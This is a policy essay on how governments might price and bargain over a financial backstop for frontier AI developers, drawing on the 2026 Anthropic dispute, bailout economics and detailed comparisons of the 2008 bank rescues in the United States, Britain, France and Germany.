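The episode is weak evidence about how long the state could manage without a developer. The two models had been on sale for three days, so very few businesses relied on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A similar order against a system that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage, and officials would have to consider it more carefully.

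### What developers need from the state

The government's own purchases seem to give it only modest power over a large developer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. The agreement was not Anthropic's only federal business, though, and Bove describes the company as heavily reliant on federal contracts. The blacklisting put much more business at risk. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business, partly because a Pentagon designation affects what other companies are willing to buy. Judge Lin's ruling, if it stands, would limit the government's ability to deter those customers.

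The government's control over sales matters more, and no developer has comparable power over the government. The Commerce Department used a single letter to stop a developer from selling its best model to anyone. It needed no new law, and the developer complied within hours.

Developers also depend on public authorities to build data centres. A large data centre needs land, permits, a grid connection and many thousands of advanced chips. The federal government controls exports of those chips, which matters to any developer that wants to build overseas. States, local governments and utilities mostly control permits and grid connections, so a federal official negotiating a backstop could promise to help with them but couldn't easily threaten to withhold them.

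Other governments are in a weaker position. When the Commerce Department acted in June, businesses and agencies in allied countries lost access to both models without having any say. A country that hosts no frontier developer has fewer permits to offer and no power to stop the developer's exports. Its market may also be small enough for a developer to leave. If such a country offered a backstop, its leverage would have to come much more from the value of the cover itself.

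### Which threats are believable

**Stopping service.** Anthropic showed in June that a developer can turn off a commercial model in an evening. A threat to do so as a bargaining tactic would be much less credible, because rivals would gladly take the developer's customers and some would never come back. A threat to leave one small country is more plausible, because the developer would lose little revenue. The threat is weaker still in defence, at least if Judge Lin's account of Claude applies to other developers' systems, because a developer without access to installed copies can withhold only support and new versions. The government could also try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth raised that possibility but did not use the Act against Anthropic, so its strength in such a case remains uncertain. An order might secure an existing model but would be a poor way to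 get researchers to build a better one.

A developer's threat to refuse government work is believable, because Anthropic carried it out. It turned down the Pentagon's terms on three days' notice and facing a possible blacklisting, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. Even Thayer, who takes the Pentagon's side, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But one refusal gave Anthropic little leverage over the terms, because the Pentagon believed it could buy from another supplier. If every cleared supplier had kept Anthropic's two restrictions, Hegseth would have had no other vendors to point to.

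Relocating abroad would take a developer years, and it would leave behind its data centres and probably many of its staff. It would also have to take its models, which the government would surely treat as an export, since the June controls covered access by foreign nationals working inside Anthropic's American offices. The government could refuse permission before the developer had time to move. A gradual move is more believable, in which a company puts its next data centre in a country with easier terms and leaves the existing ones where they are.

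A single developer that cut its spending to put pressure on the government would fall behind its competitors. A threat to slow investment is therefore believable only if all the developers would slow down together, or if each would choose to spend less under the new terms anyway.

Officials may soften the terms of a backstop before any developer complains or makes a threat. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power. It comes from others' dependence on a company's activity, not from lobbying. A developer with structural power doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, and because it doesn't need to make a threat, officials can't test whether it is bluffing.

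American policy in June 2026 partly fits the idea that a government can spare any single developer but not all of them. An executive order of June 2 set up testing of the most advanced models but made it voluntary and avoided licences. An administration official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry", although the White House adviser David Sacks had opposed licensing for nearly the opposite reason, that it would entrench the biggest companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence on one developer, Anthropic. This harsher treatment of a single company fits the idea, but Anthropic was unusually disliked, so the government might have treated another company more kindly.

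Officials can easily overestimate how much investment would fall. The fair premiums in the earlier invented example total $30 billion a year, about 2 percent of the $1.3 trillion that van Nieuwerburgh expects the industry to invest in an average year. Even if every dollar of premium reduced investment by a dollar, the loss would be less than 0.1 percent of GDP. But safety conditions could cost more than the premium if they delayed a new model for months.

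The fall in investment also depends on what officials compare the terms with. Investment may well be lower under strict terms than under generous ones, but that doesn't imply it would be lower than with no backstop. If cover is voluntary, a developer will buy it only when the deal leaves it better off. Strict terms could push investment below the no-backstop level if cover were compulsory, as in Trout's 2024 scheme, or if lenders had been counting on a free rescue and the terms convinced them they wouldn't get one.

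A developer that runs out of money doesn't need to convince anyone that it would really stop operating. The state's loss depends on why the developer failed. If the cause was particular to the company, such as one enormous court judgment, its data centres, chips and models would survive, and rivals could buy them and hire its staff. But investors might instead lose faith in AI as a whole, which is the crisis Schiff fears. The failed developer's potential replacements would then be short of money too, except perhaps for the largest technology groups. The government could lose several developers at once, even though none of them had threatened to leave.

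## Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

A government bargaining over a backstop can say it will offer neither cover in advance nor help after a disaster. If developers and their lenders believed this, they would badly need formal cover and would pay well for it. But they have good reason to doubt it, because after a large enough disaster, helping may cost the government less than refusing, and everyone involved can foresee this.

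### The commitment problem

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect houses on the plain. Once a town stands there, dams cost less than flood damage, and the government builds them. Builders foresee this and put up the houses, so the announcement fails even if the government meant it.

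The same thing can happen with AI. To use invented figures, suppose that a disaster would bankrupt the developers responsible, and that rescuing them would cost the public $20 billion while letting them collapse would cost it $50 billion. Suppose also that the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year if developers expect no rescue, but 5 percent if they expect one, because they are then less careful.

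| Developers expect | After a disaster, the state | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | Refuses | $0.5 billion |
| No rescue | Rescues | $0.2 billion |
| Rescue | Refuses | $2.5 billion |
| Rescue | Rescues | $1 billion |

Once a disaster has happened, the state does better by rescuing developers, whatever they expected, because a rescue costs $20 billion and a refusal costs $50 billion. Its best outcome is to convince everyone that it will refuse and then rescue them anyway. Developers can see this, so they expect a rescue and take more risk. The state then pays $1 billion a year, twice what a refusal that everyone believed would have cost.

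The state could let developers collapse once to make its next refusal believable. That would cost an extra $30 billion and save $0.5 billion a year afterwards, so the state would need 60 years to recover the cost. A reputation for refusing is worth more where failures are frequent and small. Few officials facing a rare catastrophe would accept the damage to make their successors more credible.

### Companies that fail together

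A government can often let one company fail because a healthy competitor will buy what is left. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models what happens to banks when that option disappears. In the model, surviving banks take over the failed ones when failures are few. But if many banks fail at once, the survivors can't afford to buy them all and outsiders would run them less well, so the regulator finds it cheaper to rescue some of them.

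A bank can therefore improve its chance of a rescue by making loans similar to those of other banks, so that it fails when they do. In the model, small banks have a stronger incentive to do this than large ones, whereas the too-big-to-fail problem mostly concerns large banks, which markets expect the state to rescue because their failure would cost too much.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, banks take out short-term debt to finance long-term investments, which is profitable until the lenders want their money back. The authorities can let a single bank struggle, but if every bank has taken this risk, they have "little choice but intervening". They use blunt tools, such as lower interest rates, that benefit everyone with short-term debt. A cautious bank has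 given up the profits and gets little from the rescue, so each bank gains more from taking the risk when the others take it too.

The rescue also encourages the risk-taking that leads to the next crisis. Farhi and Tirole would deal with this in advance by requiring banks to hold a minimum amount of assets they can sell quickly and by checking the quality of those assets.

Frontier developers share many risks. They buy similar chips, rent computing power from the same few companies and train their models in similar ways, so a weakness in one system may exist in the others. Competition is enough to explain these similarities, and there is no good evidence that developers choose the same risks in the hope of a joint rescue. Whatever the reason, if several developers fail together, the state may find no healthy rival to take over their work.

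The largest technology companies have less to gain from failing alongside the startups, because they could otherwise buy the startups' assets cheaply. Like the small banks in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a startup has more to lose by failing alone.

### What a doubtful refusal does to the price

A developer that expects a rescue has a better fallback if it doesn't reach a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, three developers would carry on without cover. Each gained $20 billion a year from cover and brought expected losses of $10 billion a year. Together they paid $45 billion a year, against a fair price of $30 billion.

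Now suppose everyone believes there is a 50% chance that the state would pay for a disaster even if it had charged nothing. Formal cover is then worth only 10 to each developer, which already has half of the protection for free. Cover adds only 5 to the state's expected losses on each developer, because the state would expect to pay the other 5 in rescues anyway. The equal split gives a premium of 7.5 each, or 22.5 in total. The price has halved and is now lenient, although no developer has threatened to leave or bargained jointly with the others. In this example, the premium falls below the fair price whenever the chance of a free rescue is above one in three.

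The state would still be right to accept, because it would expect to pay 15 a year in rescues without a deal. Under the deal it would take on losses of 30 and collect 22.5, a net cost of 7.5. An official who refuses lenient cover on principle may therefore end up granting a rescue on even more lenient terms later.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout finds some support for making the promise explicit. The American nuclear and terrorism programmes both led companies to buy more private insurance in return for a predictable government backstop. However, both programmes charged essentially flat rates, and the terrorism programme charged them only after a loss.

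### How much cheaper large banks can borrow

Nobody has measured how strongly lenders expect a rescue of AI developers. Economists have measured this expectation for large banks, where the expected rescue is called an implicit guarantee because no law promises it. Lenders who count on a rescue charge less interest, and the discount is a rough measure of their confidence.

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent in a given year, in which case its lenders would lose half their money. The lenders need about 1 percentage point of extra interest to cover that risk. If they see a 60 percent chance that the state would repay them in full, they need only 0.4 points. That 0.6-point discount saves a bank with $1 trillion of debt $6 billion a year.

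The difficulty is that nobody can observe what the bank would have paid without the guarantee. The International Monetary Fund (2014), in *How Big Is the Implicit Subsidy for Banks Considered Too Important to Fail?*, estimated it in three ways:

- It compared the interest on the bonds of systemically important banks with the interest on other banks' bonds, allowing for differences in their finances.
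- It used share prices to work out what insurance against a bank's default should cost, and compared that with the market price. Shareholders usually lose heavily in a rescue, so share prices mostly reflect the bank's own risk, while the price of default insurance also reflects the chance that the state will protect lenders.
- It took credit ratings that agencies had raised because they expected state support, and calculated how much interest the higher rating saved.

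For 2011 and 2012, the resulting estimates of the yearly subsidy were as high as $70 billion in the United States and $300 billion in the euro area. Some of the methods gave much lower figures.

The US Government Accountability Office (2014), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported less alarming results in *Large Bank Holding Companies: Expectations of Government Support*. It ran 42 statistical models of bond costs from 2006 to 2013. All 42 showed that larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed that larger banks paid more from 2011 to 2013.

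*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) also found a large fall in lenders' expectations of a rescue. It compared the largest American banks before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, using share prices to estimate each bank's risk of insolvency and debt markets to see what lenders charged for it. At the same level of risk, the banks paid much more to borrow after the collapse, which implies that lenders thought a rescue less likely. The method is better at showing how far that expectation fell than how much of it remains.

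The studies disagree partly because they cover different years and countries. Their estimates also depend on which banks they compare. Large banks may borrow cheaply because investors can easily resell their bonds, which would make the guarantee look bigger than it is. If lenders expect the state to rescue smaller banks as well, comparing the two groups makes the guarantee look smaller than it is.

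The discount also shrinks when banks are healthy, even if expectations of a rescue stay the same. If the chance of insolvency in the example fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the discount would fall from 0.6 points to 0.06. The Accountability Office tested for this by assuming crisis levels of credit risk for 2010 to 2013. Under most of its models, large banks might then have had cheaper funding again. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu's result is harder to explain this way because they hold the risk of insolvency constant.

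The best evidence that a government can make a refusal to rescue more believable comes from banking after 2008. Governments backed their announcements that they would stop rescuing banks with laws that let regulators impose losses on a large bank's lenders while keeping its essential services open. They also required the biggest banks to issue debt that could absorb those losses. No comparable arrangements exist for frontier AI developers.

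### The rescues of March 2023

Two bank failures in March 2023 tested those reforms. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10 after its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance. Two days later, the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. They did not protect shareholders or certain lenders, and later recovered the cost of the guarantee through a charge that fell mostly on large banks.

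Silicon Valley Bank was not on the official list of banks important to the global financial system, but officials worried that customers of other regional banks would panic next. Their concern fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's account better than the usual idea of a bank that is too big to fail.

Credit Suisse was on the list, and Swiss regulators had a plan for its failure that would have turned much of its debt into shares, so that lenders bore the losses. They set the plan aside on March 19 and arranged a takeover by UBS. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion Swiss francs of UBS's possible losses and up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while the holders of about 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds got nothing. UBS gave up the guarantees that August, and taxpayers did not have to cover any losses.

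The Swiss authorities had prepared an alternative to a rescue and chose not to use it in a crisis, which counts against relying on reforms alone. Both cases also show that a rescue can protect some people and not others. Silicon Valley Bank's customers kept their deposits, but its owners lost their investment.

A government that can help victims without saving the AI developer keeps much of its bargaining position over a backstop, but it would have to convince developers' owners that it could do one without the other. In the bargaining example, suppose there is an even chance that the state would compensate victims but let the developer go bankrupt. The developer still needs cover as much as before, while the state's added cost from covering it falls to 5. The total premium is then 37.5 instead of 22.5.

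### OpenAI's "backstop" in November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government might help finance data centres through a backstop or guarantee. According to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*, she said this could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let the company borrow more against each investment. Large banks got the same benefits from their implicit guarantee.

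Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours, saying it had "muddied the point". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail."

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the "US has at least 5 major frontier model companies" and that if one failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials confirmed that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

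Sacks's argument is better than a bare promise because it explains why the government would still want to refuse when the time came. Altman agreed, writing that if one company failed, others would do good work. But the argument works only while the other companies are healthy. Later that month Sacks said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, adding, "We can't afford to go backwards". Asianet Newsable reports that Sacks still opposed bailouts and was puzzled that anyone had read the remark as support for one. By May 2026, no longer AI czar, Sacks was equating a halt in AI progress with "halting the U.S. economy", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026).

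These statements are consistent, because the state can do without one developer more easily than it can do without all of them. A lender who believed everything Sacks said could still expect a rescue if several developers failed together.

In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not federal support for the whole industry, which would also benefit OpenAI. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and server production. It had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment. Warren accepted that such tools can be legitimate industrial policy, and asked whether OpenAI would share any gains from them with the public.

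In the letter, Warren also cites reports that OpenAI has relatively little debt of its own, while its partners have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. Lenders who expected the state to protect OpenAI might therefore give most of the discount to companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave.

The argument was about data centre financing, but Altman had also talked about catastrophes. In a podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that the government ends up as the insurer of last resort when something gets big enough. After Friar's remarks, he said he had meant events such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. That combination could be the most expensive one for taxpayers, because the state would pay for the worst losses without having collected a premium or set any conditions.

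### What the pledges of 2026 can bind

A year later, Democrats in Congress tried to rule out a rescue. Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution with 11 other Democrats on October 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution opposes federal help for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms exposed to them (Casar, 2026). It lists the tools the government might use, including emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and guarantees of company debt. Failed developers would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law or took excessive risks would have to give back their gains.

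Senator Schiff (2026) makes a similar pledge in *No AI company is too big to fail*, writing of the industry and its investors, "We won't bail them out". He also planned a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

These pledges have no legal force. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) notes that the House resolution only expresses an opinion and leaves existing law on financial assistance and bankruptcy unchanged. The resolution also lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its supporters could reintroduce it with better prospects, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Waters is in line to chair the House committee that oversees finance. But even a unanimous vote would not remove the emergency tools. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) explains that the Federal Reserve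 needs only its own board and the Treasury secretary to approve emergency loans, and that the Treasury can use its fund with the president's approval.

Since 2010, the law has barred the Federal Reserve from using emergency loans to save a single failing company or lending to insolvent borrowers. It can still lend through a programme open to a wide group, which its own rules define as at least five eligible borrowers. A promise not to rescue is therefore fairly believable for one developer, but much less so for a whole industry that is in trouble but not yet insolvent.

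Congress could pass a binding ban on rescues, but a later Congress could repeal it in a crisis. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down the bank rescue. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell almost 9 percent that day, and the House passed an amended version on October 3. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* attributes the rescues of that year to fear that "inaction would wreck the economy". Many of the legislators who voted for the rescue disliked it as much as Schiff does now.

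A pledge can still discourage a rescue by making it politically embarrassing. That may be enough to stop a rescue whose benefits are small or uncertain. To stop the rescue in the first example, officials would have to mind the embarrassment as much as a $30 billion loss to the public.

The House resolution is also about a financial collapse. It promises public support for Americans hurt by a crash, but does not address compensation for people harmed by an AI system. Schiff comes closer, warning that companies may be liable for "the damage their agents do in the wild" and that others will not bear the risk. If a government extended the resolution's promise to victims of an AI accident, it would need a way to recover the money from the developer, or it would be paying the developer's bill.

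### Whether an AI disaster would bring a rescue

Trout sets two conditions for expecting a public rescue after an AI disaster. The harm must be large enough to force an emergency response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. Trout thinks the first condition holds until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. Trout considers the second increasingly likely because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital.

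A huge disaster doesn't always lead to a rescue. Trout's counterexample is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. An explosion on a drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for months. BP, the main company responsible, relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but Trout's brief review suggests it got little charity. Within two months BP had agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, even though federal law would normally have capped its liability for economic damage at $75 million. The spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion.

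BP could afford to pay, and the United States had other oil companies. The same approach would probably work with the largest technology companies. It would work less well with a startup that could not pay, or after an accident that damaged confidence in every developer at once.

Public anger could also make a rescue less likely. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American operators faced stricter regulation and slower growth. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that anyone who expects a similar backlash after an AI disaster should be less inclined to expect a bailout, since the two are to some extent mutually exclusive.

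After the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government rescued Tepco, the plant's owner, despite public fury at the company. Even while the reactors stood idle, the government lent Tepco the money to compensate victims, and in 2012 it put 1 trillion yen into the company and took majority control. It needed Tepco to keep running because the company supplied electricity to Tokyo and employed the people who had to clean up the plant.

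## Who set the terms in the bank rescues of 2008

A government that decides on a rescue still has to settle the terms with the companies it is rescuing. In October 2008, several governments did this within days of one another. They faced similar panics but set widely different prices and conditions for their banks. Some banks would have collapsed without help, while others could plausibly have refused it. AI startups and the largest technology companies differ similarly in how badly they need a backstop.

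### The offer to nine American banks

On October 13, ten days after Congress approved the American rescue, the heads of nine large banks came to the Treasury. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson gave each of them a one-page agreement to sell shares to the government and told them to sign it before they left, according to a New York Times account quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Paulson vs. Bank Execs* (2008). *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the rescue fund's special inspector general (SIGTARP), reports that the nine banks held about 75 percent of the assets of American-owned banks.

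The Treasury paid the nine banks $125 billion in total. In return it received preferred shares, which paid a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that. It also received ten-year warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a price set in advance. The warrants covered shares worth 15 percent of the investment.

Warrants let taxpayers share in a bank's recovery. Suppose the Treasury put $10 billion into a bank whose shares cost $20. Its warrants would let it buy $1.5 billion of shares at that price, or 75 million shares. If the price rose to $30, the warrants would be worth $750 million. If it fell to $10, the Treasury would not use them.

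The other conditions were mild. *Bank Recapitalizations* (2013), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, notes that the banks could keep paying ordinary dividends at their latest level and were not required to lend. The first pay limits mostly concerned severance for each bank's top five executives. The 5 percent dividend the government received was half of what the investor Warren Buffett had obtained from Goldman Sachs in a similar deal.

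It is uncertain whether any of the nine banks could have refused. International Business Times' *Paulson in 2008 told bank CEOs they would be forced to accept* quotes Paulson's talking points, which described opting out as not "tenable" and warned reluctant banks that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) recounts that Richard Kovacevich of Wells Fargo, which had avoided most of the bad mortgages, asked why he was there to discuss bailing out the others. Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said Kovacevich would get a call the next day telling him that Wells Fargo was short of capital and would be unable to raise any privately.

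One of those regulators, Comptroller of the Currency John Dugan, said in a statement the next day that the nine had "agreed to participate" and called them "already strong" (OCC, 2008).

Paulson threatened the banks but also offered them capital at an attractive price. *The Power of Inaction* (Woll 2014) reports that Vikram Pandit, the head of Citigroup, exclaimed at the meeting, "This is really cheap capital!" Naked Capitalism compared the meeting to "Mafia strong-arming", while Phillip Swagel, a Treasury economist at the time, remembered "a deal so attractive that banks would be unwise to refuse it". Both descriptions are fair, because the offer was very favorable to Citigroup but was imposed on Wells Fargo.

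### What identical terms did

The Treasury itself chose identical terms. Charging the weaker banks more would have shown investors how weak some of the largest banks were, and the Treasury feared they would panic. The inspector general found that senior officials had serious concerns about the health of some of the nine banks while presenting the programme as one for healthy banks.

The Treasury wanted every bank to join on the same terms, so officials made those terms "intentionally generous" to keep the stronger banks, which needed the money least, from opting out. Weaker banks therefore got generous terms too, although Citigroup would probably have accepted much worse than 5 percent.

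*Bank Recapitalizations* cites valuations that imply the Treasury overpaid both Citigroup and Wells Fargo, but Citigroup by more than five times as much. Citigroup received $25 billion for securities worth about $15.5 billion, a subsidy of about $9.5 billion. Wells Fargo received $25 billion for securities worth about $23.2 billion, a subsidy of about $1.8 billion. On these figures, the Treasury overcharged Wells Fargo only in comparison with Citigroup, or in the sense that it sold the bank capital it didn't want.

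The effort to hide which banks were weak also didn't work very well. Citigroup and Bank of America still had the worst-performing shares of the group, and a senior official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York acknowledged that investors still saw Citigroup as weaker than the others.

Veronesi and Zingales (2008), in a December draft of *Paulson's Gift*, calculated that the plan had raised the value of the banks' shares and debts by $109 billion and cost taxpayers between $112 billion and $135 billion. On that estimate, the rescue moved money from taxpayers to the banks' investors and created no value. Their published version of 2010 put the investors' gain at $130 billion and the taxpayers' cost at $21 billion to $44 billion, for a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion. Creditors of Citigroup and the former investment banks gained the most, while JP Morgan's shareholders lost.

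Culpepper and Reinke calculate that the government eventually made a profit of $8 billion to $10 billion on the financial part of the rescue. Veronesi and Zingales measured what the terms were worth when the Treasury agreed to them, so the two findings are compatible. Suppose the Treasury invests $10 billion for a year at 5 percent in a bank that has a one in ten chance of failing and losing everything. Nine times out of ten it earns $0.5 billion, but on average it loses $0.55 billion. The results of an AI backstop could mislead in the same way, because a premium below expected cost would probably produce a surplus every year until the first catastrophe.

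The large banks also got better treatment than small ones later on. The nine had their money within weeks, while small banks had to apply and could wait up to six months. SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015) reports that the government let the largest banks leave the programme without meeting its established criteria but held small ones to stricter standards. In November 2009 regulators agreed on unpublished guidance that let the remaining large banks repay faster, according to SIGTARP's *Exiting TARP Repayments by the Largest Financial Institutions*. About 210 of the 707 banks that took money were still in the programme in early 2013, all with assets below $10 billion, and many had missed dividend payments.

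Small banks find it harder to raise capital, which explains some of this without favouritism. But it suggests that large companies may gain more from how officials apply the terms than from the terms themselves. Even if an AI backstop had the same written conditions for everyone, officials could still apply them leniently to the developers they least want to upset.

### How far terms varied between countries

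*Time to buy or just buying time* (King, 2009), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared the rescues in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. These governments put money into banks in forms that included ordinary shares, preferred shares and debt that could turn into shares.

King used the market prices of 52 large banks to judge who benefited. The cost of insuring a bank's debt against default fell around the announcements in all six countries, so the banks' creditors gained. Shareholders mostly did not, as bank shares did worse than the wider market in every country except the United States. King attributes the US exception to favourable rescue terms. In a later version of the study, King (2019) again found that banks with favourable government support outperformed foreign rivals.

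The prices in Woll's comparison support King's explanation. Governments' opening rates for capital ranged from 5 percent in the United States to 12 percent in Britain, with most between 8 and 10 percent. Warrants raised the effective price of American capital above 5 percent, but they don't fully account for the gap, because Ireland also took ten-year warrants and still charged 8 percent.

Conditions also varied. Britain stopped banks with state capital from paying ordinary dividends without permission, banned bonuses for 2008 and told them to return small-business lending to its 2007 level. France required overall lending to grow by 3 to 4 percent a year. Germany capped senior executives' pay at €500,000 and based the price of its support partly on each bank's risk.

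If prices and conditions were the whole story, British taxpayers should have done best. They lost money, while American and French taxpayers made some.

### HSBC says no

Culpepper and Reinke explain this result by looking at which banks took part. Like Paulson, the British government wanted an industry-wide plan. Alistair Darling, the finance minister, hoped to put capital into the weak banks and to persuade HSBC, which did not obviously need it, to join them.

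HSBC refused state capital and told officials it would sue if they tried to force it to accept. It sent the head of its British business, rather than its chief executive, to the meetings with Darling. Barclays had been unsure it could raise enough money privately and had kept the state's offer open. After HSBC's refusal, it found investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. So only the two weakest large banks, RBS and Lloyds (which was taking over HBOS), took state capital.

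The American banks that disliked Paulson's offer were about as healthy as HSBC. Between January 2007 and October 2008, HSBC lost 14 percent of its market value, JP Morgan 13 percent and Wells Fargo 7 percent, while other large banks in the two countries lost nearly half. But the American banks earned much more of their money at home. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain, less than it made in Hong Kong. JP Morgan earned about three quarters of its income in the United States, and Wells Fargo nearly all of it.

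A bank's home regulator can make business harder for it for years after a dispute. If an angry regulator cut a bank's profits at home by a quarter, HSBC would lose 5 percent of its total profits and Wells Fargo would lose 25 percent. HSBC could therefore risk a fight, and did not have to threaten to move its headquarters. In the bargaining model, this low dependence on the other side gave HSBC a good fallback. Culpepper stresses in a summary of the research that HSBC's strength came from how little it needed Britain, rather than from its importance to the British economy.

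The usual idea of structural power doesn't quite fit this case, because British officials had not anticipated that HSBC would refuse what they wanted and found out only by asking. Culpepper and Reinke compare this to poker, where a strong hand wins only if the player stays in the game and shows it.

Culpepper and Reinke test their explanation against the alternative that lobbying decided the terms. American banks had more access to the leaders of their Treasury than British banks had to theirs, and Paulson himself had run Goldman Sachs. If lobbying had decided the terms, healthy American banks should have done better than HSBC. Culpepper and Reinke also extend the comparison to France and Germany. Crédit Mutuel, a healthy French bank with 94 percent of its income from France, took state capital along with the other five big French banks. Deutsche Bank, which earned most of its income abroad,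 stayed out of the German scheme.

The table combines their figures with prices from *Bank Recapitalizations*.

| Country | Opening price of capital | Healthy banks and their share of income from home | Did they take state capital? | Public gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5%, plus warrants | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | About 8% | Crédit Mutuel 94% | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
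| Britain | 12% | HSBC 22% | No | Loss of $14 billion |
| Germany | 9–10%, depending on risk | Deutsche Bank 27% | No | Loss of $55 billion |

The French and German cases also help rule out the explanation that a few large banks can resist a government more easily than many small ones. Banking was concentrated in both France and Britain, but a healthy bank blocked the plan only in Britain.

Culpepper and Reinke answer the objection that HSBC refused because 12 percent was too expensive by noting that Barclays paid its private investors even more to avoid the state, and that the warrants made the American terms similarly costly for a healthy bank that recovered quickly. Their reply is fairly convincing about why banks avoided state capital, since the banks also feared interference and the stigma of a rescue. It is harder to reconcile with the valuation of Wells Fargo's deal, which implies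 that the bank paid less than a market price even with the warrants included.

### How much of the public return came from healthy banks

The pattern in the table rests on only four countries, and refusals by healthy banks explain which banks took part better than they explain how much governments made or lost. Culpepper and Reinke value the warrants from JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at $3 billion in one passage and $4 billion in another. A year's dividends on the roughly $60 billion the three banks received would add about $3 billion, so the Treasury made perhaps $7 billion from its strongest banks.

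The gap between the American gain and the British loss is more than $20 billion. Even if HSBC had joined on American terms and paid as much as all three of those banks together, Britain would still have lost about $7 billion. Most of the difference must come from how badly the weak banks did after the rescue. Britain ended up owning large parts of RBS and Lloyds, which wrote off enormous losses. Its high dividend gained it little because the state was mostly charging banks it already owned.

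Wells Fargo's health is also in some doubt. In 2009 regulators placed it among the weaker large banks, alongside Citigroup and Bank of America. By then it had taken over Wachovia, a troubled rival, so the ranking doesn't prove that it was weak when Paulson made his threat. But it was in the middle of the takeover at that point, which may have given it more reason than HSBC to accept extra capital, regardless of its regulator's power over it.

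Culpepper and Reinke defend flat pricing on the grounds that it brought in healthy banks and, with warrants, made them contribute to the cost of the rescue. *Bank Recapitalizations* instead argues for higher prices and tougher conditions for riskier banks. Its main concern is moral hazard, and it cites two studies that found banks took more risk after receiving the money, although another found no decline in the quality of their loans.

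The two positions partly apply to different stages of a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, the losses on bad loans already exist, and a flat price that brings in the healthy banks may recover more of the cost. Before a crisis, a price that rises with risk can still give a company a reason to be more careful. An AI backstop agreed in advance would be priced before a crisis, so the apparent success of flat terms in 2008 is a poor reason to copy them.

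### When banks leave the rescue to the state

Woll argues that banks had the most power where they could avoid a joint response, so that the government had to deal with them piecemeal. They could decline to organise and pay for a rescue themselves. They needed no secret agreement to do this, because each bank could simply wait. HSBC's decision to turn down public money was a different kind of refusal.

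The weekend before Lehman Brothers failed, American officials gathered the heads of the twenty largest banks and investment houses and asked them to form a group that would take over Lehman and sell it off in pieces. Ten years earlier, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had arranged a similar private rescue of the hedge fund LTCM. This time the banks had troubles of their own and expected more failures, and no private rescue emerged. Within a month the Treasury was buying shares in nine banks.

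Banks can profit from waiting even when they would all benefit from acting. In a hypothetical case, ten banks would each lose $3 billion if a rival collapsed, and could prevent the collapse by paying $1 billion each. A joint rescue would be worthwhile, but if the banks expect the state to pay once they have failed to agree, each saves $1 billion by doing nothing.

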